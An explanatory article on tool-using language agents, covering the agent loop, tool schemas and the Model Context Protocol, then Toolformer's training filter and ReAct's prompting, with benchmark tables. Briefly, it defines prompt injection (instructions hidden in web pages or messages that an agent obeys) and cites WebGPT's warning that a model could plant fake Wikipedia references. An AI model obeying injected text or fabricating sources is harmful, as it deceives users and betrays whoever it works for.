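# Tool-using language agents that learn from feedback: Toolformer, ReAct, Reflexion and the safety of autonomous action

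## What a tool-using language agent is

A tool-using language agent is a language model that acts through other software. The model writes a command, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. This repeats until the task ends. Such agents search the web, edit files, query databases and make bookings. A model without tools can only describe such work. It lists steps for the user to carry out one at a time, as Granados (2026) writes for the Agentic AI Foundation, an open-source industry group. It also has to guess at whatever it cannot see.

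Tools let an agent act without a user first checking its output, which makes agents useful but also makes their mistakes more serious. A reader may notice an error in a sentence about a flight, whereas a wrong command can cancel the ticket.

### Tokens, weights and context

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words or parts of words. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) write the probability that a model M gives to the token z_(n+1) after the sequence z_1 to z_n as p_M(z_(n+1) | z_1, …, z_n). To produce text, whether a sentence or a command, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again for the next one.

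A model's weights and its context determine the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. The weights are the learned numbers inside the network. They change only through training and are the same for every user and task. GPT-J, the model that Schick and colleagues trained, has 6.7 billion weights, and the larger GPT-3 has 175 billion. The context is the text that the model reads before producing its next token: the instructions, the earlier steps and the results of any tools. It is specific to the current conversation. If a fact is in neither the weights nor the context, the model can only guess at it.

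### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move a Friday flight to Saturday morning, provided the change costs less than 80 euros. The model cannot contact the airline itself, so a program around it, called the scaffold, does. The scaffold runs the loop, executes the model's commands, stores any memory and enforces permissions.

Before the model writes anything, the scaffold places a description of each available tool in the context. One of the descriptions might look like this, in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data:

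```json
{
  "name": "change_flight",
  "description": "Moves a booking to another flight and charges any fare difference to the card on file.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "booking": { "type": "string", "description": "Booking reference" },
      "new_flight": { "type": "string", "description": "Flight number" },
      "date": { "type": "string", "description": "Date as yyyy-mm-dd" }
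    },
    "required": ["booking", "new_flight", "date"]
  }
}
```

The model reads the request and the descriptions, and first writes a call to a search tool. The scaffold recognises the call by its format, runs the search and adds the answer to the context: a flight at 07:40 for 95 euros more, and one at 10:05 for 62 euros more. This returned text is the observation. The model now reads everything again, the request and its own earlier call included, and writes a second call:

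```json
{ "name": "change_flight",
  "arguments": { "booking": "K7QX2M", "new_flight": "XY412", "date": "2026-12-12" } }
```

The scaffold sends the change to the airline and returns the confirmation to the model. The model then writes an ordinary sentence to the traveller. Since that reply contains no tool call, the loop stops.

Commercial systems work this way. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's program executes calls and sends back results as long as the model's replies end in a tool call. Each new request repeats the earlier messages because the model keeps no record of them between requests. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that each call also has an identifier so that the scaffold can match it to its result. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide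 for its GPT models, describes the same sequence.

Writing a command and executing it are separate steps, which matters for safety because the scaffold can check the call, refuse it, or show it to a person before executing it. The developer does not always control the execution step. Anthropic executes calls to some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and one request may trigger several searches before the developer's program receives anything.

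### How current systems describe tools

The model has access to a tool's description and output but not its code, so a careless description can leave out information it needs. If the flight tool's description omitted the charge to the card, nothing in the context would show that using the tool spends money. Anthropic's *Define tools* ranks detailed descriptions as by far the most important factor in tool performance and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool. This is a vendor's advice, given without figures, but it follows from the model's reliance on the description. Descriptions also take up space in the context. OpenAI inserts them into the model's instructions, where they count against the context limit, and suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn.

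Early systems wrote their calls as loosely formatted text. Toolformer, for example, put a calculation in square brackets in the middle of a sentence. Most current systems use a typed schema like the one above, which names each input, gives its type and marks which inputs are required. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's calls match the schema, but a call that matches the schema can still be wrong.

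*Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, a proposal by the user fredericbarthelet (2025) to change the rules for tool errors, gives another flight example. A booking tool's schema can express the required date format but not the rule that the date must be in the future. A model asks for 12 December 2024 when the current date is in August 2025. If the tool replies only "Invalid params", and the scaffold keeps even that from the model, the model cannot tell what was wrong. The proposal reports that the code editor Cursor typically sent the same failing request three times in such cases. If the reply instead explains that dates must be in the future and gives today's date, the model can ask for December 2025. The proposal's evidence that this would raise completion rates is the Cursor observation and a worked example, not measurements. Still, it is hard to fault the reasoning that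 a model needs to read what went wrong in order to correct it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to outside systems, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program that offers tools, called a server, lists them in a common format, and any scaffold with a matching client can request the list and call the tools on it. An airline could write one server for many different agents. Use has grown quickly, and in July 2026 the maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

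In the version they released that month, the server handles each request separately and keeps no session open. To connect the steps of a task, a tool can return a label, such as one for a seat on hold, which the model passes back in its next call. The information linking the steps is therefore kept as plain text in the model's context. A tool can also pause for an answer from the user, so the flight tool could ask for approval before charging the 62 euros.

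Not all of the protocol's safety provisions are mandatory. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses "must" for the rule that clients distrust a tool's annotations about its behaviour unless the server is trusted. But it uses only "should" for the recommendation that a human be able to deny a tool call, so a scaffold that executes every call without asking anyone can still comply.

### The agent loop in notation

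Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, give a compact statement of the loop. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t and takes an action a_t. The context at that point is everything so far:

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_(t−1), a_(t−1), o_t)

The agent draws its action from a policy π(a_t | c_t), which gives each possible action a probability given the context. In the flight example, o_1 is the traveller's request, a_1 the search, o_2 the list of flights, a_2 the change of booking, o_3 the confirmation and a_3 the closing message. The trajectory is the full record of the attempt, including any reasoning the model wrote.

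For a language agent the policy comes straight from the token probabilities. If an action a consists of the tokens z_1 to z_n, then

π(a | c) = p(z_1 | c) × p(z_2 | c, z_1) × … × p(z_n | c, z_1, …, z_(n−1))

when the program samples from the model's probabilities as they stand. It follows that an agent can treat the same request differently on two occasions. One success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

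By the definition of c_t, whatever enters the context stays there and affects every later action. If the model misreads the fare at step 2, the mistake can still affect what it does at step 10. The context also mixes text from the user with text from strangers. A web page or an airline's message may contain instructions that the model follows as if the user had given them, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection.

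A scaffold can keep a summary instead of the whole history. WebGPT, an OpenAI system from 2021, began each step with a fresh context containing a written summary of the current state, which was its only memory of earlier steps. This saves space but may drop something the agent needs later.

### Three routes by which feedback changes behaviour

The agent's policy is π_θ(a_t | c_t), where θ is the model's weights, a_t is the action at step t, and c_t is the context at that step. Feedback can change the agent's choices by only three routes: updating θ, changing the context during an attempt, or changing it between attempts.

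Training alters θ. An airline might collect thousands of rebooking attempts and train the model to make successful ones more probable. Observations within an attempt alter c_t. For example, a tool might reject a date and return the reason, which the model then uses to choose a better date for its next call. Written lessons alter the context with which a later attempt begins. After a failure, the model might write that this airline quotes fares without baggage fees, and the scaffold would store the note and add it to the model's context on the next attempt.

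In *Toolformer*, Schick and colleagues trained a model on those of its own tool calls whose results made the text that followed easier to predict. In *ReAct*, Yao and colleagues left the weights of their main model frozen and prompted it to alternate reasoning and action, so it relied on observations within an attempt. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model write explanations of its failed attempts and gave it those explanations on the next try.

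The routes differ in how long a change lasts and whether people can inspect it. An observation affects only the current attempt unless someone saves it. A stored lesson persists, but a person can read and delete it. New weights affect every later user of the model, and nobody can look at billions of numbers and tell what the training taught.

Current products combine the routes, which makes it harder to tell what causes an improvement. Anthropic reports that it has trained Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use the exact schemas of its standard tools, and that Claude recovers from errors more gracefully with these tools than with custom equivalents. When such an agent reads an error message and corrects itself, both the message and the earlier training contribute to the correction. Measuring how much each contributes requires an experiment that varies one and holds the other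 fixed.

### Forerunners

All three methods had predecessors. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. They used about 6,000 human demonstrations because before this training the model did not know the format of the commands. Human judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues also warned that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more probable, would probably strengthen this behavior. WebGPT had no command for this, but they argued that the burden of proof for safety should rise with a model's capability. In *TALM*, Parisi and two co-authors (2022) reported that a model with tools clearly outperformed one of the same size without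 them on question answering and mathematics. Yao and colleagues describe SayCan, a 2022 robotics system by Ahn and colleagues, as one of a group of systems in which a language model proposes actions or plans and a separate controller chooses or executes them.

### What different kinds of study can answer

The original demonstration of a method shows that it can work on tasks its inventors chose, but rarely shows why. In training comparisons, researchers train models in different ways to find out which feedback, and in what form, produces a better agent. For methods that don't change the model's weights, they use ablations, in which they remove one part, such as the written reasoning, and see whether the gain disappears. To learn whether a lesson from one task helps or harms on later tasks, they test agents on long task sequences and let them keep their notes from one task to the next.

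Repeated-run benchmarks measure dependability by separating the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) from the chance that all k succeed (pass^k). If an agent rebooks flights correctly nine times in ten and its errors are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of completing ten bookings without a mistake. Simulated hazards let researchers see what an agent does when it could take a harmful action, without putting real people at risk, though the agent may behave differently outside the simulation. Records from deployed agents can show which failures happen in real use, what losses they cause, and what people were doing to prevent them, but companies choose much of what becomes public. Researchers also can't calculate a failure rate from a list of incidents unless they know how many runs were uneventful.

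## Toolformer: training a model to decide when to call a tool

Schick and colleagues designed Toolformer to work without the thousands of human demonstrations that WebGPT needed. They also suspected that the tool calls people find useful may not be the ones that help a model. So they gave a language model only a handful of human-written examples for each tool and had it insert calls into ordinary web text. They then chose the training examples by how much each call's result improved the model's own predictions.

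### From web text to candidate calls

The model was GPT-J and the text came from CCNet, a large collection of web pages. For each tool, Schick and colleagues wrote a prompt containing an instruction and a few annotated sentences. In one of these sentences, a question about where Joe Biden was born comes just before the word "Scranton". The prompt ends with a new text x, which the model has to copy with calls to the tool added.

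A call c consists of a tool's name and an input, written in square brackets. Once the tool has run, an arrow separates the call from its result r:

`[Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29]`

The researchers computed the probability that GPT-J would open a bracket at each position in the text. They kept up to five positions where this probability exceeded a threshold τ_s of 0.05, and sampled up to five calls at each. For the calculator and the translator, which suited fewer texts, they set the threshold to zero and allowed 20 positions with ten calls each.

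A program then executed all the candidate calls. The five tools were a calculator limited to the four basic operations, a translator from other languages into English, a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine and a calendar that returns the current date. The calendar had to use the date each page was written as the current date. Schick and colleagues took this date from the page's web address, which was possible for only about 18% of pages.

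### The loss filter

Many candidate calls are useless, so the method needs a way of sorting them without human labels. Schick and colleagues measured how well GPT-J predicts the text that follows a call. For a text of n tokens and a call at position i, the weighted loss is

L_i(z) = −Σ_(j=i…n) w_(j−i) · log p_M(x_j | z, x_1, …, x_(j−1))

where z is some extra text placed in front of x, and w_(j−i) is the weight on token x_j. The loss is high when the model gives the actual next tokens low probabilities. The researchers computed it under different choices of z:

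L_i^+ = L_i(call with its result)

L_i^− = min( L_i(nothing), L_i(call without its result) )

They kept the call only if

L_i^− − L_i^+ ≥ τ_f

with τ_f usually 1.0. The call goes in front of the whole text for this test, and not at position i, because GPT-J had not yet trained on sentences with calls in the middle. An interruption would have made its predictions worse whatever the tool returned.

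L_i^− covers the call without its result because the wording of a call can itself help predict the text that follows. GPT-J writes each call with the full text in its prompt, including the words after position i. A question about the length of the Nile makes a number of kilometres more likely even without an answer, and a search for someone's name may give away the name that comes next. If the filter compared the result only with no call, it would count any improvement due to the query as an improvement due to the tool. Taking the smaller of the two losses requires the result to improve on whichever alternative predicts better.

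The weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the first five tokens after the call, and zero for the rest. Dividing them by their sum, 3, makes them add up to 1. Weighting only these five tokens favours calls placed just before the information they supply.

One sentence in the web text says the Nile has "an approximate length of 6,853 kilometers". GPT-J inserted a question about the river's length before the number, and the question-answering system returned "6,853 km". The table shows how the filter applies to this call, using probabilities and token boundaries invented for illustration.

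| Next token | Weight | Probability with no call | With the call but no result | With the call and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| , | 0.267 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 853 | 0.200 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| kilometers | 0.133 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| , | 0.067 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted loss | | 2.22 | 2.02 | 0.17 |

With natural logarithms, the loss with no call is 0.333 × 3.00 + 0.267 × 0.69 + 0.200 × 4.61 + 0.133 × 0.51 + 0.067 × 0.69 = 2.22. The loss with the call but not its result is smaller, at 2.02, so L_i^− − L_i^+ = 2.02 − 0.17 = 1.85, and the call passes a threshold of 1.0. It would fail a threshold of 2.0, but would pass if the only comparison were with the loss with no call, since 2.22 − 0.17 = 2.05. The difference of 0.20 is the improvement that came from the question rather than the answer. Because the weights add up to 1, a threshold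 of 1.0 requires the result to make the next tokens about 2.7 times as probable, on a weighted geometric average.

### What passed the filter

The actual Nile call scored 2.08. In a passage about the temperature of Venus, a calculator call divided 735 by 499 to get 1.47, the ratio that came next in the text, and scored 1.59. The filter was less reliable on a page headed "Catch this fast train to success!" GPT-J wrote a Wikipedia search for "Fast train success", which returned a passage about a 1971 hit single by the band April Wine. The passage had nothing to do with the page but still lowered the loss by 0.92.

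A threshold of 1.0 narrowly excludes the fast-train call, but no threshold would separate the useful calls from the useless ones. Schick and colleagues judged a translation of a Portuguese heading useful although it scored 0.70, and a calendar call before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" useful although it scored 0.33. They suggest that some noise may help by training the model not to follow every result blindly, but they report no experiment on this.

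At a threshold of 1.0, the filter left about 61,000 examples with search calls, 20,600 with calendar calls and 18,500 with question-answering calls, but only 994 with calculator calls. So the researchers lowered τ_f to 0.5 for the calculator and translator, which gave 3,680 and 3,156 examples. They inserted the surviving calls and their results at their original positions in the text and fine-tuned GPT-J to predict the combined text, using up to 25,000 examples per tool. Apart from the calls, this was the kind of web text language models usually train on.

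After fine-tuning, GPT-J writes tool calls without being instructed to as it generates text. When it produces the arrow, the surrounding program pauses generation, runs the tool, inserts the result and the closing bracket, and lets the model continue.

### How well it worked

Schick and colleagues compared Toolformer with plain GPT-J and with GPT-J fine-tuned on the same web text without tool calls. They also tested Toolformer with its calls disabled, by setting the probability of the opening bracket to zero. This version has the same weights as the full one, so any difference in their results comes from using the tools, not from the training. They also included two larger models, OPT with 66 billion weights and GPT-3, which is about 25 times the size of GPT-J. No model saw worked examples of the tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

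| Benchmark | GPT-J | GPT-J, web text only | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA facts: SQuAD | 17.8 | 19.2 | 22.1 | 33.8 | 26.8 |
| LAMA facts: Google-RE | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 7.0 |
| LAMA facts: T-REx | 31.9 | 33.2 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Mathematics: ASDiv | 7.5 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Mathematics: SVAMP | 5.2 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
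| Mathematics: MAWPS | 9.9 | 9.3 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| Questions: WebQuestions | 18.5 | 18.4 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| Questions: Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.2 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| Questions: TriviaQA | 43.9 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Dates: TempLAMA | 13.7 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |
| Dates: Dateset | 3.9 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

The mathematics results are the most convincing. Toolformer used the calculator on 97.9% of the problems and scored at least twice as high as GPT-3 on all three sets. Most of the gain on ASDiv came from the calls. With calls disabled, the training raised the score from 9.6 to 14.8, perhaps because it exposed GPT-J to many correct calculations, and enabling calls raised it to 40.4.

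LAMA consists of short factual statements with the last word missing. Toolformer called its question-answering tool, Atlas, on 98.1% of them. Atlas is a language model that retrieves documents and was trained to answer factual questions. Toolformer's lead over GPT-3 on LAMA therefore shows that a small model can learn to pass questions to another system, but it also owes much to the quality of Atlas's answers.

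Schick and colleagues disabled Atlas for the three question-answering sets because it had been trained on one of them, so Toolformer had to rely on Wikipedia search. It beat the other versions of GPT-J but scored below GPT-3 on all three. The search engine often returned pages that did not match the query, and Toolformer could not rephrase a query or look further down the results.

The calendar accounts for the gain on Dateset, which has questions such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago. The other models had no access to the current date, so their low scores show only that the tool supplies information needed to answer the questions. TempLAMA contains questions about facts that change, such as a footballer's current team. Toolformer used the calendar for 0.2% of these questions, and its small gain came mostly from the search and question-answering tools.

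Toolformer had no consistent advantage over plain GPT-J on questions in six other languages about English paragraphs, where the translator should have helped. It did better in Spanish, Vietnamese and, barely, Hindi, but worse in German, Chinese and Arabic. GPT-3 also scored slightly higher than Toolformer in Chinese. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Tools Anyway?*, averaged Toolformer's gains over plain GPT-J by type of task: 30.4 points in mathematics, 14.7 on LAMA, 13.0 on dates, 5.8 on question answering, and a loss of 0.2 on the multilingual questions. In their view, a calculator helps more than a translator because language models are poor at exact calculation but were built for translation, and the translator is just another, usually smaller, language model. That is plausible, but the control with calls disabled suggests that fine-tuning on web text was also a cause.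 Fine-tuning lowered the score in several languages, while the translator raised it in all six, by about one point on average.

Tool training did not measurably worsen GPT-J's ordinary text prediction. With calls disabled, Toolformer had the same perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as GPT-J fine-tuned on the web text alone. Both scored 10.5 on held-out CCNet pages and 10.3 on Wikipedia articles.

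The method needed a sufficiently large model. Schick and colleagues repeated the training with three of the tools on four smaller models from the GPT-2 family, which had 124 million to 1.6 billion weights. Below about 775 million weights, the models scored much the same with the tools as without them. The exception was Wikipedia search, which may be easier to use. Larger models answered more questions unaided but also used the tools better, so the gap between their scores with and without tools stayed wide.

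### Who decides when to call?

It is harder to credit Toolformer with deciding when to call a tool, because how often it did so depended heavily on a decoding setting. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. Schick and colleagues relaxed this rule so that a call began whenever its opening bracket was among the k most probable tokens, and they set k to 10 in the main experiments. Raising k from 1, which is ordinary greedy decoding, to 10 increased the share of examples on which Toolformer made a call from 40.3% to 98.1% on T-REx and from 8.5% to 100% on WebQuestions.

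Toolformer's scores depended on the choice of k. On WebQuestions, it scored 18.9 with no calls, 19.3 with k = 1 and 26.3 with k = 10. On T-REx, it scored 34.9, 47.8 and 53.5 for the same settings.

At k = 1, Toolformer was somewhat selective about when it called a tool. It got 44.3% of the T-REx statements right when it made no call, compared with 34.9% of all statements when calls were disabled, so it was making calls where its own knowledge was weaker. It lost this selectivity at higher k. In the main results, training determined which tool the model called and with what input, but the researchers' choice of k largely determined whether it called one.

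### One call, and no second try

The researchers also allowed at most one call per input, to keep the model from calling tools in an endless loop. Removing that limit would not have taught Toolformer to use the result of one call as the input of another, as an agent must do to rebook a flight. The researchers had sampled the calls for each tool independently, so the training data contained no examples of this. The best approach to TempLAMA, for instance, would be to get the date from the calendar and put it into a question, which Toolformer had no chance to learn.

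Generating the data was also inefficient, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. Whether the trained model called a tool often depended on the exact wording of the input, and training did not account for the computation each call required.

A more basic limit is that Toolformer's only training signal is whether a tool call helps GPT-J predict existing text. Nobody has to check whether an answer is true or a task is complete, but training treats the text as correct. If a web page gives the wrong length for the Nile, a correct answer from the tool can raise the loss, and the filter will then discard the call.

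Prediction loss also suits only some tools. Wang and colleagues distinguish tools that gather information, tools that compute, and tools that act on the world. None of Toolformer's five tools acts on the world. Because the method executes every candidate call before evaluating it, a bad call to the flight-changing tool of the previous section would change someone's booking, whereas a bad call to a calculator only wastes a little computing time. The web text that follows the call also would not show whether changing the booking was a good idea.

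### Later self-training

Researchers soon began using tasks instead of web text and tests other than prediction loss. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces this work from Toolformer through ToolAlpaca, in which stronger models wrote demonstrations for smaller ones, to APIGen, which checked generated calls by executing them.

Toolformer could use only the tools in its training data. *TOOLVERIFIER* (Mekala, Weston and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by having language models invent 173 tools and instructions that call for them, then fine-tuning Llama-2 70B on 555 examples of choosing a tool from a list of names and descriptions. At test time, the model wrote and answered a question contrasting its two best candidates before choosing. On 17 real tools absent from its training, it produced a correct call 89.5% of the time, compared with 67.6% for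 the same base model prompted with examples. The self-questioning accounted for 8 of the 22 percentage points of improvement. The gain was smaller over the chat version of Llama-2, which reached 76.4%. The method needs three demonstrations of each new tool to fill in the inputs.

Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, had Llama-3-8B answer questions with tools available and kept the attempts that ended in the right answer. Correctness is a closer measure of what users want than prediction loss, but checking it requires an answer key, and a correct answer doesn't show that the tool was needed. When Luo and colleagues trained the model only on correct attempts that used tools, its tool use on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 7% to 75%, and its accuracy fell from 64.2% to 48.6%. Adding correct attempts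 without tools to the training data prevented this. The resulting model scored 35.3% on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, compared with 31.6% for the original model without tools, but it still did slightly worse than that model on GSM8K.

Toolformer filtered out needless calls by comparing the model's predictions with and without the tool's result. In *START*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) applied the same comparison to whole problems. Their model, QwQ-32B-Preview, was trained to reason at length but did not use Python when simply prompted to. They interrupted its reasoning with hints, such as a remark that Python might be a good idea, and ran the code it then wrote. For the first round of training, they kept problems the model solved only with the tool. For the second, they trained it on its own successful attempts.

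The final model, START, could run code up to six times per answer, so it could test a solution, read the error and try again, which Toolformer could not do. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 50.0% to 66.7%. Li and colleagues also trained a control on the same questions without tools, and it reached only 53.3%. That gap is only four of the competition's 30 problems, but START beat the control on all six benchmarks. People wrote the hints and corrected some of the training data, so START was not entirely self-taught.

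These methods still depend on people for the problems and the answers. More recent systems have the model write both, then train on them by reinforcement learning. In *Tool-R0* (2026), by Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, one copy of a model writes a request, a list of tools and the correct call, and another copy earns reward for producing a matching call. Scores on tool-use benchmarks rose by 92.5% relative to the base model, although a match doesn't prove that the call would have achieved anything. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), by Zhou, Levine and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether calls achieve their purpose. The agent first tries out the tools, then writes a task and a verification function, which is code that judges attempts at the task. The agent must also supply a solution that the function should accept and failed attempts that the function should reject, which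 lets the researchers discard badly made tasks. Training on the remaining tasks more than doubled the performance of Llama-3.1-8B on two multi-turn tool-use benchmarks.

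## ReAct: prompting a model to alternate reasoning and action

Toolformer made at most one call per input, so it could not plan a series of calls or change course after a bad result. The year before, Yao and colleagues had shown that a model could do both without further training. Their method, ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting"), gives a model a few worked examples that alternate written reasoning with actions, and the model then follows the same pattern on a new task.

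ReAct combined two lines of work. In the first, chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, which helps with arithmetic and other multi-step problems. But the model doesn't look anything up as it reasons, and a false statement early in the chain can make everything after it wrong. In the second, researchers had language models issue commands in text games and web browsers, mostly without any written reasoning about goals or progress.

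### Thoughts as actions

An agent normally chooses its action a_t from a set A of commands that its environment accepts. Yao and colleagues enlarge this set to

Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of language. They call an action from L a thought. A thought has no effect on the environment and so produces no observation. It only extends the context:

c_(t+1) = (c_t, â_t)

The thought adds no outside information, since the model produces it from its weights and the existing context, but it can make the next action easier to choose. The right action may depend on several observations scattered through a long history, and a model that has already written down what they imply doesn't have to work it out while choosing.

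Because L is unlimited, an agent would struggle to learn from scratch which thoughts are useful. So Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights whose training text included a great deal of human reasoning. They did not change its weights, but put between one and six worked examples in the prompt. Writing the examples took little skill, because a person only had to solve a task and type their thoughts alongside their actions.

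### One question, step by step

For factual questions, the agent had three actions. `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the entity's Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if the page does not exist. `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like a browser's find command. `finish[answer]` ends the task. The two search actions were deliberately much weaker than the search systems of the time, to force the model to reason about what to look for.

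One of the worked examples asks whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after. The table gives it in shortened form.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I only need to find the source of Milhouse's name. | `search[Milhouse]` | Milhouse is a recurring character in *The Simpsons*, created by Matt Groening. |
| 2 | The paragraph doesn't give the source. I could look up "named after". | `lookup[named after]` | The name comes from President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. |
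| 3 | So the answer is Richard Nixon. | `finish[Richard Nixon]` | |

The original question also mentions a musician who wrote a song about Milhouse, a detail the model drops in its first thought. In its second thought, the model writes that the search did not return the missing fact and suggests another way to find it.

Here the model writes a thought before every action. For tasks that may need dozens of actions, Yao and colleagues made thoughts sparse and let the model choose where to put them. In one household game, the agent had to put a clean knife on a countertop. It wrote a plan and a list of likely places, then visited 11 places, writing no more thoughts until it found a knife. The whole attempt took 16 actions and five thoughts.

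### Results on questions and factual claims

Yao and colleagues tested the Wikipedia agent on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two passages, and FEVER, a set of claims that may be supported, refuted or left undecided by the evidence in Wikipedia. They made the comparison prompts by deleting parts of the same worked examples. The action-only prompt had no thoughts, the chain-of-thought prompt had no actions or observations, and the standard prompt had only questions and answers. They also tried self-consistency, which samples 21 chains of thought and takes the most common answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

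| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain-of-thought with self-consistency | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Action only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct beat the action-only agent by only about two points on both sets. It also beat chain-of-thought on FEVER, where a false claim may differ from a true one by a single detail. One claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. The ReAct agent found the film's page, noted that the film dates from 2007 and rejected the claim. The action-only agent retrieved the same page but accepted the claim, and chain-of-thought accepted it without checking.

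On HotpotQA, ReAct scored slightly below chain-of-thought and even the standard prompt, which used neither tools nor reasoning. According to *ReAct Prompting*, the code page that accompanies the paper, ReAct scored 29.4 on a random sample of 500 HotpotQA questions, so using a different set of questions changed its score by as much as the gap between ReAct and chain-of-thought. The page also shows that, with ReAct, GPT-3 did slightly better than PaLM on HotpotQA but worse on FEVER, where it scored 54 and PaLM scored 62.2.

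Combining ReAct with self-consistency worked best. One version started with ReAct and switched to self-consistency if it had no answer after seven steps, or five on FEVER. The other started with self-consistency and switched to ReAct when no answer appeared in at least half the samples. On HotpotQA, sampling many chains added 4.0 points to plain chain-of-thought, and ReAct added another 1.7. On FEVER, adding ReAct to self-consistency added 4.2 points. The combinations needed only three to five samples to match self-consistency with 21. Yao and colleagues noted in a blog post that all these scores were far below those of specialised systems, which reached 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER after training on roughly 140,000 and 90,000 examples.

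### What went wrong in 200 trajectories

To find out why ReAct scored lower than chain-of-thought on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues labelled 200 attempts by hand, 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each method.

| Outcome | Label | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Correct answer | Invented reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| Wrong answer | Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
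| Wrong answer | Uninformative search result | 23% | – |
| Wrong answer | Invented reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Wrong answer | Right answer, worded differently from the key | 29% | 28% |

Invented facts account for more than half of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. That difference is large enough to be convincing even in a small sample, but the difference among correct answers is only four attempts. The labellers could also tell which method they were judging, because only ReAct's trajectories contain searches.

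ReAct made more reasoning errors. Yao and colleagues blame the fixed pattern of thought, action and observation, which leaves the model less free to organise its reasoning. Their count of reasoning errors includes loops in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. They suspected that greedy decoding caused these loops but did not test this. Uninformative searches caused almost a quarter of the failures, because the model had trouble recovering and finding a better query. An agent that relies on observations is less likely to make up an answer, but it needs those observations to be useful.

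The answer key was a problem for both methods. For example, the model lost a point for calling a man Israeli where the key had "Israel-American". A few answers in the key were also out of date. One hotel had grown since the question was written, and only ReAct found its current size.

### Fine-tuning on successful attempts

ReAct prompting worked badly with smaller models. The 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM did worse on HotpotQA with ReAct than with any of the other prompts, because they had to learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. Yao and colleagues then had the largest PaLM generate 3,000 ReAct trajectories that ended in correct answers, and fine-tuned the smaller models to reproduce the thoughts, actions and observations in them.

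Fine-tuning reversed the ranking, making ReAct the best of the four methods at both sizes. After fine-tuning on ReAct trajectories, the 8-billion-weight model beat every prompted version of the 62-billion-weight model, and the 62-billion-weight model beat every prompted version of PaLM-540B. Fine-tuning on standard answers or chains of thought helped much less. Yao and colleagues think this mainly taught the models to memorise facts, some of them false, whereas ReAct trajectories taught them how to look facts up. They tested fine-tuning only on HotpotQA.

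Selecting such training data by correct final answer still lets in some flawed trajectories. If the 6% rate from the hand-labelling also holds here, about 180 of the 3,000 trajectories reached the right answer through invented facts or faulty reasoning.

### Household tasks and shopping

ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent moves around a simulated home and handles objects. WebShop is a simulated store with 1.18 million real product listings, where the agent has to buy an item that fits a description. Yao and colleagues tested agents on 134 unseen ALFWorld games and 500 WebShop instructions. For ALFWorld, they tried six prompts per task type, each containing two worked examples. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in full.

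| Method | ALFWorld, best run | ALFWorld, average | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 45 | – | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 71 | 57 | 40.0 |
| ReAct with restricted thoughts | 53 | 48 | – |
| Imitation learning | 37 | – | 29.1 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | – | – | 28.7 |
| Human experts | – | – | 59.6 |

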